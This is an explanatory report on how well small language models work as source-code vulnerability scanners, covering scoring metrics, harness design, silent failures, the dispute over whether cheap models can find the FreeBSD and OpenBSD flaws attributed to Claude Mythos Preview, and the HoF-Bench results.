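# Small language models as vulnerability scanners: missed bugs, refusals and empty answers

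## What a language-model vulnerability scan is and what counts as a miss

A language-model vulnerability scanner is a program that sends source code to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and collects what it writes about security flaws in that code. Developers run such scanners before they merge a change into a product, and security teams run them on old code that nobody has reviewed for years. Many teams choose small or openly released models because they cost little per call and some run on a team's own machines, so private code never leaves them.

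A scan that reports nothing is hard to interpret. The code may be sound, the model may have missed a flaw, or the model may not have analyzed the code at all.

### Vulnerabilities and CVEs

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to do harm. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define harm as damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, as when an attacker reads data, changes it or knocks a service offline. A bug that prints the wrong date on an invoice does not qualify under these rules because it has no security impact.

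SQL injection is a classic vulnerability. A vulnerable login page inserts whatever the visitor typed directly into a database command, so a visitor can change what the database does by typing part of a command instead of a name. A page that avoids this sends the name separately, as data. The source code of the two pages can look almost the same, which is a large part of why scanning is hard.

A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, usually just called "a CVE", is a public label for one disclosed vulnerability, so that people can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Software makers, open-source projects and research groups assign CVEs under the program's rules. Under these rules, two conditions that cause trouble only in combination count as one vulnerability. When it is unclear whether there are one or two, the test is whether each flaw could be fixed independently. A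 separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), names types of flaw. For example, SQL injection is a CWE entry, while a particular SQL injection in a particular product may have a CVE.

Testers can use CVEs to evaluate a scanner by running it on a project's code from before a fix and checking whether it reports the known flaw. This test is incomplete because CVEs cover only publicly disclosed flaws, and a company's private code can contain many vulnerabilities that will never get a CVE number.

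### Rules and models

Automated code scanning is much older than language models. Traditional tools do static application security testing (SAST), examining code without running it. They mostly apply rules written in advance, such as one that flags any database command built from text a visitor supplied. In *LLM Security Automation Isn’t a Drop-In Scanner Yet*, Liran Tal, co-author of a scanner benchmark from the security vendor Snyk, writes that these tools are appealing because the same input gives the same findings and many products re-examine only what has changed.

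A rule can only match patterns that somebody thought to write down. Whether a particular user should be allowed to open a particular patient's record depends on what the application is for, which a general-purpose rule can't take into account. A language model can at least try to judge this, since it uses variable names, comments and surrounding logic much as a human reviewer would. But its results are less repeatable. Tal notes that the same command on unchanged code can produce a different report, and that turning down the model's random sampling reduces the variation without removing it.

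A rule-based tool is programmed to record its findings in a fixed format, whereas a language model generates text. The model usually returns the requested list of findings, but it can also return a refusal, half a list, or nothing.

### One scan from start to finish

The harness is the software around the model. It chooses the code, calls the model, reads the answer and turns it into a report. Each complete run over the same code is a pass.

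Harnesses come in two broad designs. In a fixed pipeline, the harness determines what the model will see. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), who work at AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability detection, describe a deliberately minimal scanner of this kind in *HoF-Bench*. Their harness puts the chosen source files into the request, a median of 911 lines per task. In some runs, a model first prepares a short briefing on what the component does and where outside input enters. In an agent, the model works in a loop. It requests a file or a word search, the harness returns the result, and this repeats until some stopping point. Tal points out that what an agent has seen by the end depends on the order in which it opened things, so two agent passes over the same code may rest on different evidence.

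In either design, the model works through the code and writes an answer, which the harness must parse to extract the findings in a form that software can process. A finding is a structured claim about a flaw. In *HoF-Bench*, each finding has fields for the file and line range, the root cause, what an attacker controls, the impact, the supporting evidence and a confidence value. If the answer does not fit the expected form, the harness can prompt the model again, and Simecek and colleagues cap the number of retries.

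The next step is triage, which throws out weak findings before a person has to look at them. In the AISLE scanner, a model reviews each finding three times in sequence, and then another call to a model, the arbiter, makes the final decision from the code. Triage can also discard a correct finding. If that was the only finding, the final report is empty even though the model had spotted the flaw.

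The scanner produces a report for a person or a decision for a machine. Many teams connect it to the system that merges new code, which blocks the merge if the scanner reports any findings and allows it otherwise. It's possible that nobody reads the model's answer.

### Small models, open weights and active parameters

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model. Customers use a proprietary model by sending requests to the vendor's servers, and they usually never learn its size.

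A model's size has become harder to define because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Much of such a model consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token (a word or a fragment of one). The parameters that the model uses for each token are its active parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B has 21 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active per token. Each of its layers has 32 experts and uses 4 of them for each token. The active share of all parameters, about 17%, is higher than the one eighth of experts in use because the parts of the model outside the experts process every token.

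The number of active parameters largely determines how much computing each token takes, and the total number determines how much memory the machine needs. GPT-OSS 20B is small by both measures and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, so a good laptop can run it. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Simecek and colleagues also tested, activates only 13 billion parameters per token but has 284 billion in total, so it takes relatively little computing per token but a lot of memory to host.

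In this report, a "small model" is a cheap one, either an open model that uses a few billion parameters per token (up to 13 billion in the AISLE tests) or a vendor's "mini", "nano" or "flash" version, whose size the vendor usually doesn't disclose. In July 2026, GPT-OSS 20B cost $0.03 per million input tokens, compared with $2.50 for GPT-5.6 terra, which Simecek and colleagues class as a frontier model.

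### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a program has 100 functions, of which 10 are known to be vulnerable and the other 90 are sound. A scanner flags some of them. A flag on a vulnerable function is a true positive, and a flag on a sound one is a false positive, or false alarm. A vulnerable function that the scanner doesn't flag is a false negative, or miss. A sound function that it doesn't flag is a true negative.

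Three ratios follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of the vulnerable functions that the scanner flags.
- Precision is the share of the flags that are right.
- Specificity is the share of the sound functions that the scanner leaves alone.

The table applies them to four imaginary scanners.

| Scanner | True positives | False negatives (misses) | False positives | True negatives | Recall | Precision | Specificity |
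|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scanner | 6 | 4 | 9 | 81 | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| Flags everything | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0% | undefined | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 50% | 10% | 50% |

A scanner that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, because its owner must still check all 100 functions by hand. One that flags nothing is also useless, although it never raises a false alarm. Its precision is zero divided by zero, which Tal, using a similar example, calls technically perfect. This is a good reason not to quote precision on its own.

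Plain accuracy, the share of functions judged correctly, is an even worse measure. The silent scanner gets about 90 of 100 functions right and the ordinary one about 87, so the scanner that found six real vulnerabilities scores lower than the one that found none.

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, built its Benchmark test suite to address this problem. The score is recall plus specificity, as fractions, minus one. The ordinary scanner scores 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5. The other three score zero, the same as guessing.

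Precision also depends on how rare vulnerabilities are. If the ordinary scanner checks 1,000 functions, including the same 10 vulnerable ones, with the same recall and specificity, it still finds 6. But it now flags 99 of the 990 sound functions, so its precision drops from 40% to about 6%. Real code is mostly sound, so a test set with a high proportion of vulnerable functions will overstate any tool's precision on real code.

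Testers use different standards to decide whether a flag is correct. *RealVuln* (John Pellew and Faizan Raza, 2026) counts a finding as a hit if it names the correct file and an acceptable weakness type and is within ten lines of the real flaw. Simecek and colleagues are stricter, requiring the finding to identify the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact as the real flaw. A finding that points to the correct line but explains the flaw poorly could pass the first test and fail the second, so recall figures from the two are not directly comparable.

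Measuring specificity also requires code that somebody has established to be safe. Pellew and Raza included 120 traps among their 796 labelled entries. These are patterns that look dangerous but are not, such as a login function that looks vulnerable to SQL injection but relies on a library that handles the input safely. *HoF-Bench* has only vulnerable cases, so it can measure recall but not specificity. Simecek and colleagues also do not call an unmatched finding a false positive, because it might be a real flaw that nobody has labelled yet.

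### Four ways a scan of vulnerable code can end

Take one vulnerable function and one pass of a scanner over it. The pass can end in four ways.

1. The right finding. The report names the actual vulnerability, perhaps with some false alarms beside it.
2. Only wrong findings. The report lists problems, but the real one is not among them. Somebody may still notice the flaw while checking the false alarms.
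3. A clean report. The model answered, and its answer was that it found no vulnerability.
4. An empty answer. The call returned no usable content, whatever the cause, be it a refusal by the model, a block by the provider or a plain technical fault.

Only a correct finding warns anyone about the vulnerability. Any other outcome leaves the flaw unreported, which is a miss for the code's owner. These misses are different evidence about the model, however. A clean report on vulnerable code means the model misjudged it, while an empty answer contains no judgement and would have been the same if the function were safe.

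Many scan reports show "0 issues" both when the model found no bugs and when it gave an empty answer or the call failed. This happens because the harness collects findings into a list, and none of these cases adds anything to it. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes one cause, replies that the harness cannot parse, and proposes two design principles to prevent the problem, which are never to report a failure as a pass and to keep "not analyzed" separate from "clean".

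*Beyond F1* (2026), which tests scanners that inspect AI model files for security problems, gives separate labels to a completed scan with no findings, a scan that reached no judgement, and a scanner that crashed or produced unreadable output. Testers of source-code scanners can make a similar distinction by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the researchers reran an analysis later if it had left no report file.

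SARIF, the standard file format for scan results, published by the standards body OASIS, can also record the difference between a clean scan and a failed one. If a tool never began its analysis, the list of results must be null, meaning no value, or absent. If the analysis began and found nothing, the list must be present and empty. But a scanner that starts properly and then gets an empty answer from its model has also begun its analysis, so its list of results will be empty too. Only a flag for whether the run succeeded or an error notice elsewhere in the file can then distinguish it from a clean scan. OASIS forbids software that reads the file to assume that a failed run holds complete results, but this rule only helps if the harness noticed the failure and recorded it.

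A silent failure occurs when the harness records a failed or incomplete scan as a clean report. Software that checks the number of reported vulnerabilities will then get zero and let the code through.

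## Recognising a bug in isolated code and finding it in a whole file

A scanner can miss a vulnerability because the model never examined the faulty function closely, or because it did and misjudged it. A test that gives the model the faulty function measures only its judgement. In April 2026 many people took such a test as proof that small models could also find the faulty function themselves, and the dispute that followed produced some of the clearest public evidence on the difference between finding and judging.

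On 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented a new Anthropic model as strikingly capable at computer security. Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave a group of technology companies access, under the name Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in important software. The flaws used to showcase the model included a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both free operating systems.

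Within two days, Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap, open-weight models had recovered much of the same analysis. Fort is founder and chief scientist of AISLE, the vendor whose staff also built *HoF-Bench*. A post on the forum LessWrong soon repeated the result under the title *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, objected that AISLE had not shown this, because nobody had given a cheap model a large codebase and a vague request and got Mythos's bugs back.

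The dispute was also about whether small models could turn a flaw into a working attack, which a scanner doesn't need to do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* treats building attacks as a separate ability from finding flaws, and as the one in which Mythos Preview was a major advance.

### An easy bug and a hard one

The FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is in code that supports network file sharing. One function copies data from an incoming message into a 128-byte block of memory without checking that the data fits, which is about the most familiar mistake in C programming. Nearly all the evidence is in a few neighbouring lines, and the only other fact a reader needs is that the length of the data comes from the sender.

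The OpenBSD flaw is in code that handles selective acknowledgements (SACK), the messages a receiving computer sends to report which parts of a transmission have arrived. Recognising it requires combining three facts. The code never checks one value against a lower limit. It compares positions in the transmission using arithmetic that wraps around, like a car's odometer, and gives wrong answers when two positions are very far apart. Under the right conditions, it also deletes every entry in a list and then tries to use an entry that no longer exists. Each fact looks fairly harmless on its own, and the wraparound is the one that requires mathematics.

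### AISLE's tests on isolated code

Fort gave the FreeBSD function to eight models, each in a single call with no tools. He also told them that the function handles credentials read from the network and that the length value comes from the incoming packet. All eight, including the smallest, GPT-OSS 20B, reported the overflow and rated it high or critical.

"Small" describes this group only loosely, though, since DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, ten times as many as GPT-OSS 20B.

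Fort graded the same eight models' answers on the OpenBSD function from A+ to F. GPT-OSS 120B, with 5.1 billion active parameters, recovered the full chain and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's. Kimi K2 recovered most of the chain. DeepSeek R1 considered the wraparound but argued that it wasn't a problem. Qwen3 32B had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw 9.8 out of 10, but it called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

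A further test used a decoy from the OWASP Benchmark, a short Java program that looks vulnerable to SQL injection. It puts a visitor's text into a list with two fixed words, removes the first item, and builds a database command from one of the two that remain. The item it uses is a fixed word, so the visitor's text never reaches the database. The right answer is that the code is safe today but fragile. Fort tested more than 25 models on it, and many large ones called it a serious vulnerability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 traced the list but misidentified the item the program uses.

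| Model | FreeBSD flaw found | Fixed FreeBSD code judged safe | OpenBSD grade | Java decoy judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ | no |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− | yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | B+ | no |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− | 4 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1 of 1 | not run | C+ | no |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C | yes |
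| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D | no |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F | 3 of 4 |

Fort calls this pattern the jagged frontier, meaning that ability doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size or price, and that the ranking of models changes from task to task. The ranking does change here, but it's hard to say how much of the change is due to luck, because Fort reports only one graded answer per model on the OpenBSD flaw.

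Fort's full results only weakly support his description of the decoy test as close to inverse scaling, with small models beating large ones. Every Claude Haiku, every GPT "mini" and "nano" model from the 4.1 and 5.4 generations, and both Gemini "flash" models got the decoy wrong, while two larger proprietary models, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right three times out of three. His claim relies on GPT-OSS 20B, the exception among the small models. Fort also notes that he first ran this test in May 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 now passes it.

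### The same function after the fix

After Fort published, Chase Brower wrote on X that GPT-OSS 20B still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the corrected FreeBSD function. Fort called this a fair test and ran the vulnerable and corrected versions through most of the same models, usually three times each. Fort added the results, including the column for fixed code, on 9 April.

On the vulnerable version, the models reported the flaw in all 20 runs. On the fixed version, they gave the right answer in only 6 of 19 runs. Three of those six came from GPT-OSS 120B, the only model that was right in all three runs on both versions. The most common mistake was to argue that the length could be negative and so pass the new check, but the program stores the length in a type that has no negative values.

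GPT-OSS 20B gets an OWASP score of zero for this pair, the same as a scanner that flags everything. It gave the same answer when the flaw was gone, so its correct answer on the vulnerable function doesn't show, at least in this test, that it detected the flaw. Fort suspects that his prompt nudged the models towards finding something. This is plausible, and a real scanner's prompt usually does the same.

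There is a more general reason to be suspicious of a bare "vulnerable" verdict. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on classic code metrics, such as a function's length or number of branches, did as well at vulnerability discovery as leading language models. When the researchers changed the value of a metric, the language models' predictions tended to change with it. Adding a single length check barely alters these metrics, so a model that judged a function by its general appearance would flag it both before and after the fix. Nobody has shown that this happened in AISLE's test, and GPT-OSS 120B clearly did something better.

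### Semgrep's reply

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning products, answered on 17 April with *Needles and haystacks* (2026). The paper tested five models on the same two flaws: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were flagship models at the time, and DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, which the company classes as open-source. For each flaw, each model was given the whole file eight times and only the faulty function eight times, for a total of 160 runs. The prompt asked the model to find the vulnerability, which implied that there was one, but did not describe it. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the models ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had tools available.

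Semgrep scored each answer on whether it named the right function as its main finding and how much of the flaw it explained. In the table, "lower down" means the answer mentioned the right function but led with a different bug. For the OpenBSD function on its own, "fully" means the answer contained all three facts. Runs not listed in a cell were misses or empty answers, which Semgrep counted separately.

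| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | never | fully in 1, partly in 7 | lower down in 7 | main finding in 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | lower down in 2 | partly in 8 | main finding in 2 | main finding in 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | never | never | never | main finding in 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | lower down in 1 | fully in 2, partly in 6 | never | main finding in 4 |
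| Qwen 3.6-plus | main finding in 1, lower down in 7 | fully in 1, partly in 7 | lower down in 1 | main finding in 7 |

When given whole files, the models reported the function with the bug as their main finding in 3 of 80 runs, and no model did so reliably. They named it somewhere in their answer in 21 of the 80 runs.

Models identified the FreeBSD flaw in 2 of 40 runs when given the whole file and in 35 of 40 when given only the function, without any hint about the packet. The figure of 35 comes from Semgrep's run-by-run table, in which DeepSeek R1 has the right function in four runs. According to Semgrep's prose, that model had five misses and three empty answers, which would lower the total to 31. So almost all the difficulty with this flaw was in locating it. The OpenBSD flaw remained hard even in isolation. Only 4 of 40 answers had all three facts, and the missing one was nearly always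 the wraparound. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on it in all eight runs, even with only the isolated code to examine.

Semgrep's test included no small models, so it is evidence only that strong models fail at the task. Weaker models would likely fail too, but that is not certain, because model rankings varied across AISLE's tests. DeepSeek R1 is the only model that both companies tested on the isolated functions. Semgrep's setup was also deliberately simple, and most teams that run a scanner seriously would put more software around the model.

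### A correct description and a wrong verdict

In Semgrep's first run of DeepSeek R1 on the OpenBSD function alone, the model's answer mentioned the missing limit, the wraparound and the deleted list entry, but concluded "The code is safe". The scoring looked for those three components, so it gave the answer full marks. Semgrep added a footnote classing the answer as a false negative.

That is the right call, but the answer is also a clean report, since the model delivered a verdict and listed no finding. Semgrep had already located the code for the model, and the text contained all the facts, but the model's final judgement was wrong. A person reading the full text might well have caught the bug. A harness that reads only the verdict or the list of findings would have recorded zero vulnerabilities.

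Checking answers for the right keywords can inflate recall figures, because it counts a run as a hit even if the model mentions the bug and then dismisses it. Semgrep's automatic score counted such a run as a hit until someone read the answer. AISLE's B− for the same model reflects a similar answer, in which the model mentioned the wraparound and then dismissed it.

### Are small models enough?

Both companies sell scanning products, and each drew a lesson that suits its business. Fort concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model, and AISLE later advertised more than 200 CVEs found with widely available models and "a more effective system built around them". Semgrep, whose traditional product applies fixed rules, concluded that language models do best when a rule-based filter first picks out the places to examine, and it called the result "not unwelcome". But both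 published enough for outsiders to check their work, transcripts in one case and run-by-run scores in the other.

The argument that people took from AISLE's post was roughly that small models found the same bugs as Mythos, so small models are enough. To get from one to the other, all of these have to hold:

1. Given the faulty function, small models recognise the bugs that Mythos found.
2. Recognising a bug in a function that somebody has picked out is comparable to finding it.
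3. If it isn't, software around the model can do the picking out.
4. The false alarms are few enough, or easy enough to filter, that someone will notice the real bug.

The evidence that small models recognise the bugs is strong for the FreeBSD flaw and weak for the OpenBSD one. Fort acknowledges that his prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound behaviour. Of Semgrep's 40 unhinted answers, 36 missed that behaviour. GPT-OSS 120B's A+ is still impressive for a model of its size, but it shows what the model could do with a hint.

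Fort calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and points out that he gave them no tools and no chance to explore. Semgrep argues more sharply that confirming a known bug is far easier than discovering an unknown one. It recalls how vendors rushed to show that their tools could find Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, once everybody knew about it. Semgrep also says that AISLE's prompts described how the specific flaw worked. That is a bit strong for the FreeBSD prompt as Fort describes it, though the prompt did tell the model that the length comes from the packet, which is the one fact that isn't visible in the function. Semgrep's results, 35 of 40 against 2 of 40, are the better argument.

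Most of the disagreement is about whether software can pick out the relevant code. Fort argues that a well-designed harness narrows the search before the model has to judge anything, and that Anthropic's does so too. Anthropic's researchers had Claude rank the files in a project by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and started at the top of the list. Mythos therefore had help with the search as well, but a ranked list of files is much less help than one function with a note about where its input comes from.

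Fort had already run a harder test, which was online by 14 April, three days before Semgrep's post. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase through the same steps, so the model never has to choose where to look. Fort ran it on the entire 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, with no hint about which function to check. GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.4 detected the flaw in all three runs, GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini in two each, and Qwen3 32B in one. Only Qwen3 32B flagged the fixed version, in one run.

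Small models succeeded here where flagships failed in Semgrep's whole-file test, but differences in method and scoring explain at least part of the apparent contradiction. Like the *HoF-Bench* harness, AISLE's scanner adds briefings and repeated reviews, and its prompts are tuned for memory errors in C, such as the FreeBSD flaw. Semgrep asked a plain question. Fort also seems to count a run as a detection if the flaw appears anywhere among the findings, whereas Semgrep required it to be listed first. Opus 4.6 had the right function in seven of its eight FreeBSD answers, so a looser rule might have passed them.

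GPT-OSS 20B flagged the fixed function every time when given the function alone. In the scanner it never flagged the fixed function, but it missed the bug in the vulnerable code one time in three. The repeated reviews probably explain the change. This is the best evidence for Fort's thesis in either post, because only the software around the model had changed.

The whole-file test also has limits, some of which Fort states himself. He gives no whole-file result for the OpenBSD SACK flaw, the one on which the models had differed. When he tried the scanner on 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had discovered earlier, it reliably detected only a handful. He reports detailed results for the one it handled best, on which GPT-5.4 scored three out of three and the nano and mini versions each scored one out of three. He expects the scanner to miss most of the 15, along with many of the more complicated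 logic bugs AISLE has found.

### Fifty files and a pile of false alarms

In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, a security blogger outside AISLE who also sells training courses on this kind of work, then reran AISLE's scanner with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B. Both models confirmed the FreeBSD flaw when given only the faulty file, but both seemed to miss it when the blogger scanned the surrounding subsystem of about 50 files and 20,000 lines.

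Gemma's scan produced 157 candidates, of which 30 survived review, and the flaw was not among them. The model described a length check that doesn't exist in the code and concluded that the copy was safe. The GPT-OSS scan produced 173 candidates, of which 21 survived review. It found the flaw, but the reviews conflicted and the finding was discarded along with 46 other uncertain ones.

The first misses were due to chance, not the wider scope. The scanner shows the model one file at a time, so the model was given the same view of the faulty file in both scans. In repeat scans of that file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs, and GPT-OSS's reviews kept it in 11 of 14.

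The number of false alarms grows with every added file. clearbluejar checked all 30 of Gemma's surviving findings against the source code, and only one was a real defect, unrelated to the FreeBSD flaw. The FreeBSD flaw was not on the list, and if it had been, it would have been one of about thirty findings to check. An extra step, in which the same model had to check whether an outsider could actually reach each suspected flaw, cut the 30 findings to 5 and the 21 to 4. When clearbluejar put the real finding through this step, it survived all five tries.

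Fort had the same problem at a larger scale. His scan of the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, left hundreds of findings after the automatic review. He sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Some were real bugs that nobody had reported, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. All of that weekend's scans and tests cost under $100 in model fees. This is good evidence that cheap models can find new bugs in a large codebase. It gives little indication of how many they missed, because nobody knows how many bugs were there and nobody examined most of the lower-ranked findings.

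So the fourth condition, that someone will notice the real bug, depends on a person or a stronger filter at the end. A small model in a harness that shows it every file has a decent chance of reporting a simple flaw whose evidence is in one place. Neither company reported a small model finding a flaw like the OpenBSD one from a whole file.

### When the evidence is in another function

Fort told the models that the length came from the network. In an unfamiliar project, a scanner has to work that out by tracing the value back through the functions that handled it. Researchers who tested detectors on whole projects attributed many failures to this kind of tracing, in a study first posted in January 2026 and later expanded.

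The enlarged version covers five specialised detectors built on language models, two general coding agents (Codex and Claude Code) and four traditional analyzers, with 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. The agents had the highest recall but struggled with complex code. The January version, with 222 vulnerabilities, breaks down the misses in detail. RepoAudit, a language-model agent that follows data from function to function, performed best on 64 flaws in C and C++ code, mostly from the Linux kernel, and found 27 of them. KNighter, which uses a language model to write checking rules for a conventional analyzer, found none, and neither did Semgrep's rule-based scanner with its stock rules.

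The researchers attributed all 128 of those last two tools' misses to a failure to identify which of the project's own functions mattered. In one case, a Linux function obtained memory through a kernel-specific routine and then returned early without releasing it. Tools that watch for standard routines such as "malloc" would not detect that allocation.

RepoAudit didn't have this problem, because the researchers had given it the exact functions to watch. It still missed 37 of the 64. In 13 cases it misread the order in which the code would run, and in 11 the flaw depended on the timing of several threads running at once. It missed most of the others because calls were nested deeper than the three layers it follows by default, or because the model overlooked a decisive statement.

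False alarms had related causes, although the two versions rank them differently. In the January version, the largest cause was shallow reasoning across functions, at 37% of 363 false alarms. In the enlarged version, that cause accounts for about 15% of 5,896 false alarms, and 63% come from tools that wrongly treated harmless code as security-relevant. The labelling rule explains some of this difference, because the researchers checked for wrongly chosen code first and filed the warning there if they found it, even when the reasoning across functions was also poor. In one example of shallow reasoning, Claude Code reported a memory leak in a function that exits early without cleaning up. The function looks wrong in isolation, but the function that calls it does the cleanup.

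*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz et al., 2025) used a test set built from 879 CVEs and found that agents with access to code across functions told vulnerable code from harmless code better than plain language models did. Both were inconsistent and sometimes erred by overthinking the checks that made code safe. In the project-scale study, Codex made about 32 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a search, per reported warning, against about 21 for Claude Code, and a much smaller share of Codex's warnings were false. The researchers think the extra tool calls help explain the gap, though the two agents also ran on different models.

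## How many known vulnerabilities small models find

The FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws show how a scan can go wrong, but they are too few to measure a miss rate. Measuring one requires having each model scan for every flaw in a large set of real vulnerabilities whose locations and causes are documented. Simecek and colleagues published such a test for small models, HoF-Bench, in July 2026.

### Ninety-five bugs and ten models

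AISLE's public Hall of Fame lists the CVEs its systems have discovered. HoF-Bench takes 95 of them from eight open-source projects. Four are C projects that much of the internet relies on: the encryption libraries OpenSSL and GnuTLS, the download tool curl, and the Apache web server. The other four are web projects in PHP or JavaScript, such as the medical-records system OpenEMR. For each project, the researchers chose one version that contained all the flaws selected from it. The flaws range from SQL injection and missing permission checks to memory errors, and 31 of the 95 involve more than one file.

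All ten models ran in the same minimal scanner, which has an optional briefing, three reviews and an arbiter. Each model scanned the files for each CVE four times with the briefing and four times without, for a total of 7,600 runs. The scanner accepted at most five findings per pass.

GPT-5.6 terra, the only large model in the study, judged each finding against the known answer, without information about which model had written it. A CVE counted as found if at least one of the four passes produced a strict match, and partial matches did not count.

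| Model | Active parameters | Price per million input tokens | Found with briefing | Found without briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | undisclosed | $1.00 | 65 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | $0.09 | 62 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | undisclosed | $0.75 | 58 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | undisclosed | $1.50 | 56 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.1 billion | $0.04 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 3 billion | $0.14 | 50 | 49 |
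| Gemini 2.5 Flash | undisclosed | $0.30 | 47 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | undisclosed | $0.20 | 46 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.6 billion | $0.03 | 40 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 6.5 billion | $0.15 | 38 | 36 |

With four attempts at each of the 95 known vulnerabilities, the best model found 65 (68%) and missed 30. GPT-OSS 20B found 40 and Mistral Small 4 found at most 38. With only 95 cases, the uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for the best result is 58.5% to 76.9%), so the order of neighbouring models in the table means little. Price was a poor guide to performance. DeepSeek V4 Flash came second at a small fraction of the price of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

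Many teams won't scan everything four times, and a single pass found on average 68% of what the same model found in four, or about 34 of the 95 CVEs for an average model in this group. In 62% of the cases where a model found a CVE, at least one of its four identical passes missed it.

Spreading the passes over several models found more CVEs than repeating one model. One pass from each of the four best models would find about 68. Four passes of GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128, while twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 for $66. All ten models together found 84 in 40 passes with the briefing.

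The briefing raised the combined total from 493 to 514 finds out of a possible 950, a gain small enough to be chance, but it reduced the number of CVEs that every model missed from 16 to 11.

### Why C was harder

The language of the code mattered more than the type of flaw. The table gives the results with the briefing.

| Language | CVEs | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by every model |
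|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The models found C flaws harder to spot even when the same kinds of flaw occurred in all three languages, so bugs particular to C, such as memory errors, don't fully explain the difficulty. The benchmark includes 37 flaws in authorization and authentication, the checks on who a user is and what they may do. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw of this kind, 5.8 found each PHP flaw and 3.0 found each C flaw. Flaws were also harder to find in larger amounts of source code, even within C.

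Simecek and colleagues speculate that the point where outside input enters the web projects is usually visible in the files the model receives, while many C flaws depend on a state that builds up over many function calls, some of them in other files. This fits the project-scale study of C, C++ and Java, in which many failures came from tracing values between functions. The CVEs that every model missed include subtle flaws in how curl checks certificates, while every model found an SQL injection in OpenEMR.

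HoF-Bench suggests that a cheap model can find most flaws of this kind in a web application when it is given the right file. The outlook for a large C codebase is much worse, since the median model missed about two thirds of the C flaws in four passes.

### Findings that the scanner threw away

In some of the failed passes, the model found the flaw but the harness's triage rejected it. The researchers used the saved triage verdicts to calculate that a lighter triage, with one or two reviews and no arbiter, would have passed 645 findings that the full triage rejected. The judge matched 70 of them to the known CVE.

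The heavier triage left a combined total of 1,007 finds, where a single review would have left 974, because the later steps also restored correct findings that the first review had rejected. Either way, the effect is a few percent, which is small next to the differences between languages.

The paper gives less information about passes that ended with no usable answer. Its recall figures divide by all 95 CVEs, so such a pass lowers recall as much as a wrong answer does. Simecek and colleagues say further training might reduce the number of answers that broke the required format, but they don't say how many there were. They released the raw records, which include the model requested and the model that answered for each call, so an outsider could try to count these answers.

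### How far to trust the 68%

HoF-Bench lists one to seven files for the scanner to examine, always including the vulnerable one. It therefore measures the chance that a model spots a flaw when the right file is among the few it is told to examine. This is easier than the task most scanners face, because a real scan has to cover all the other files too.

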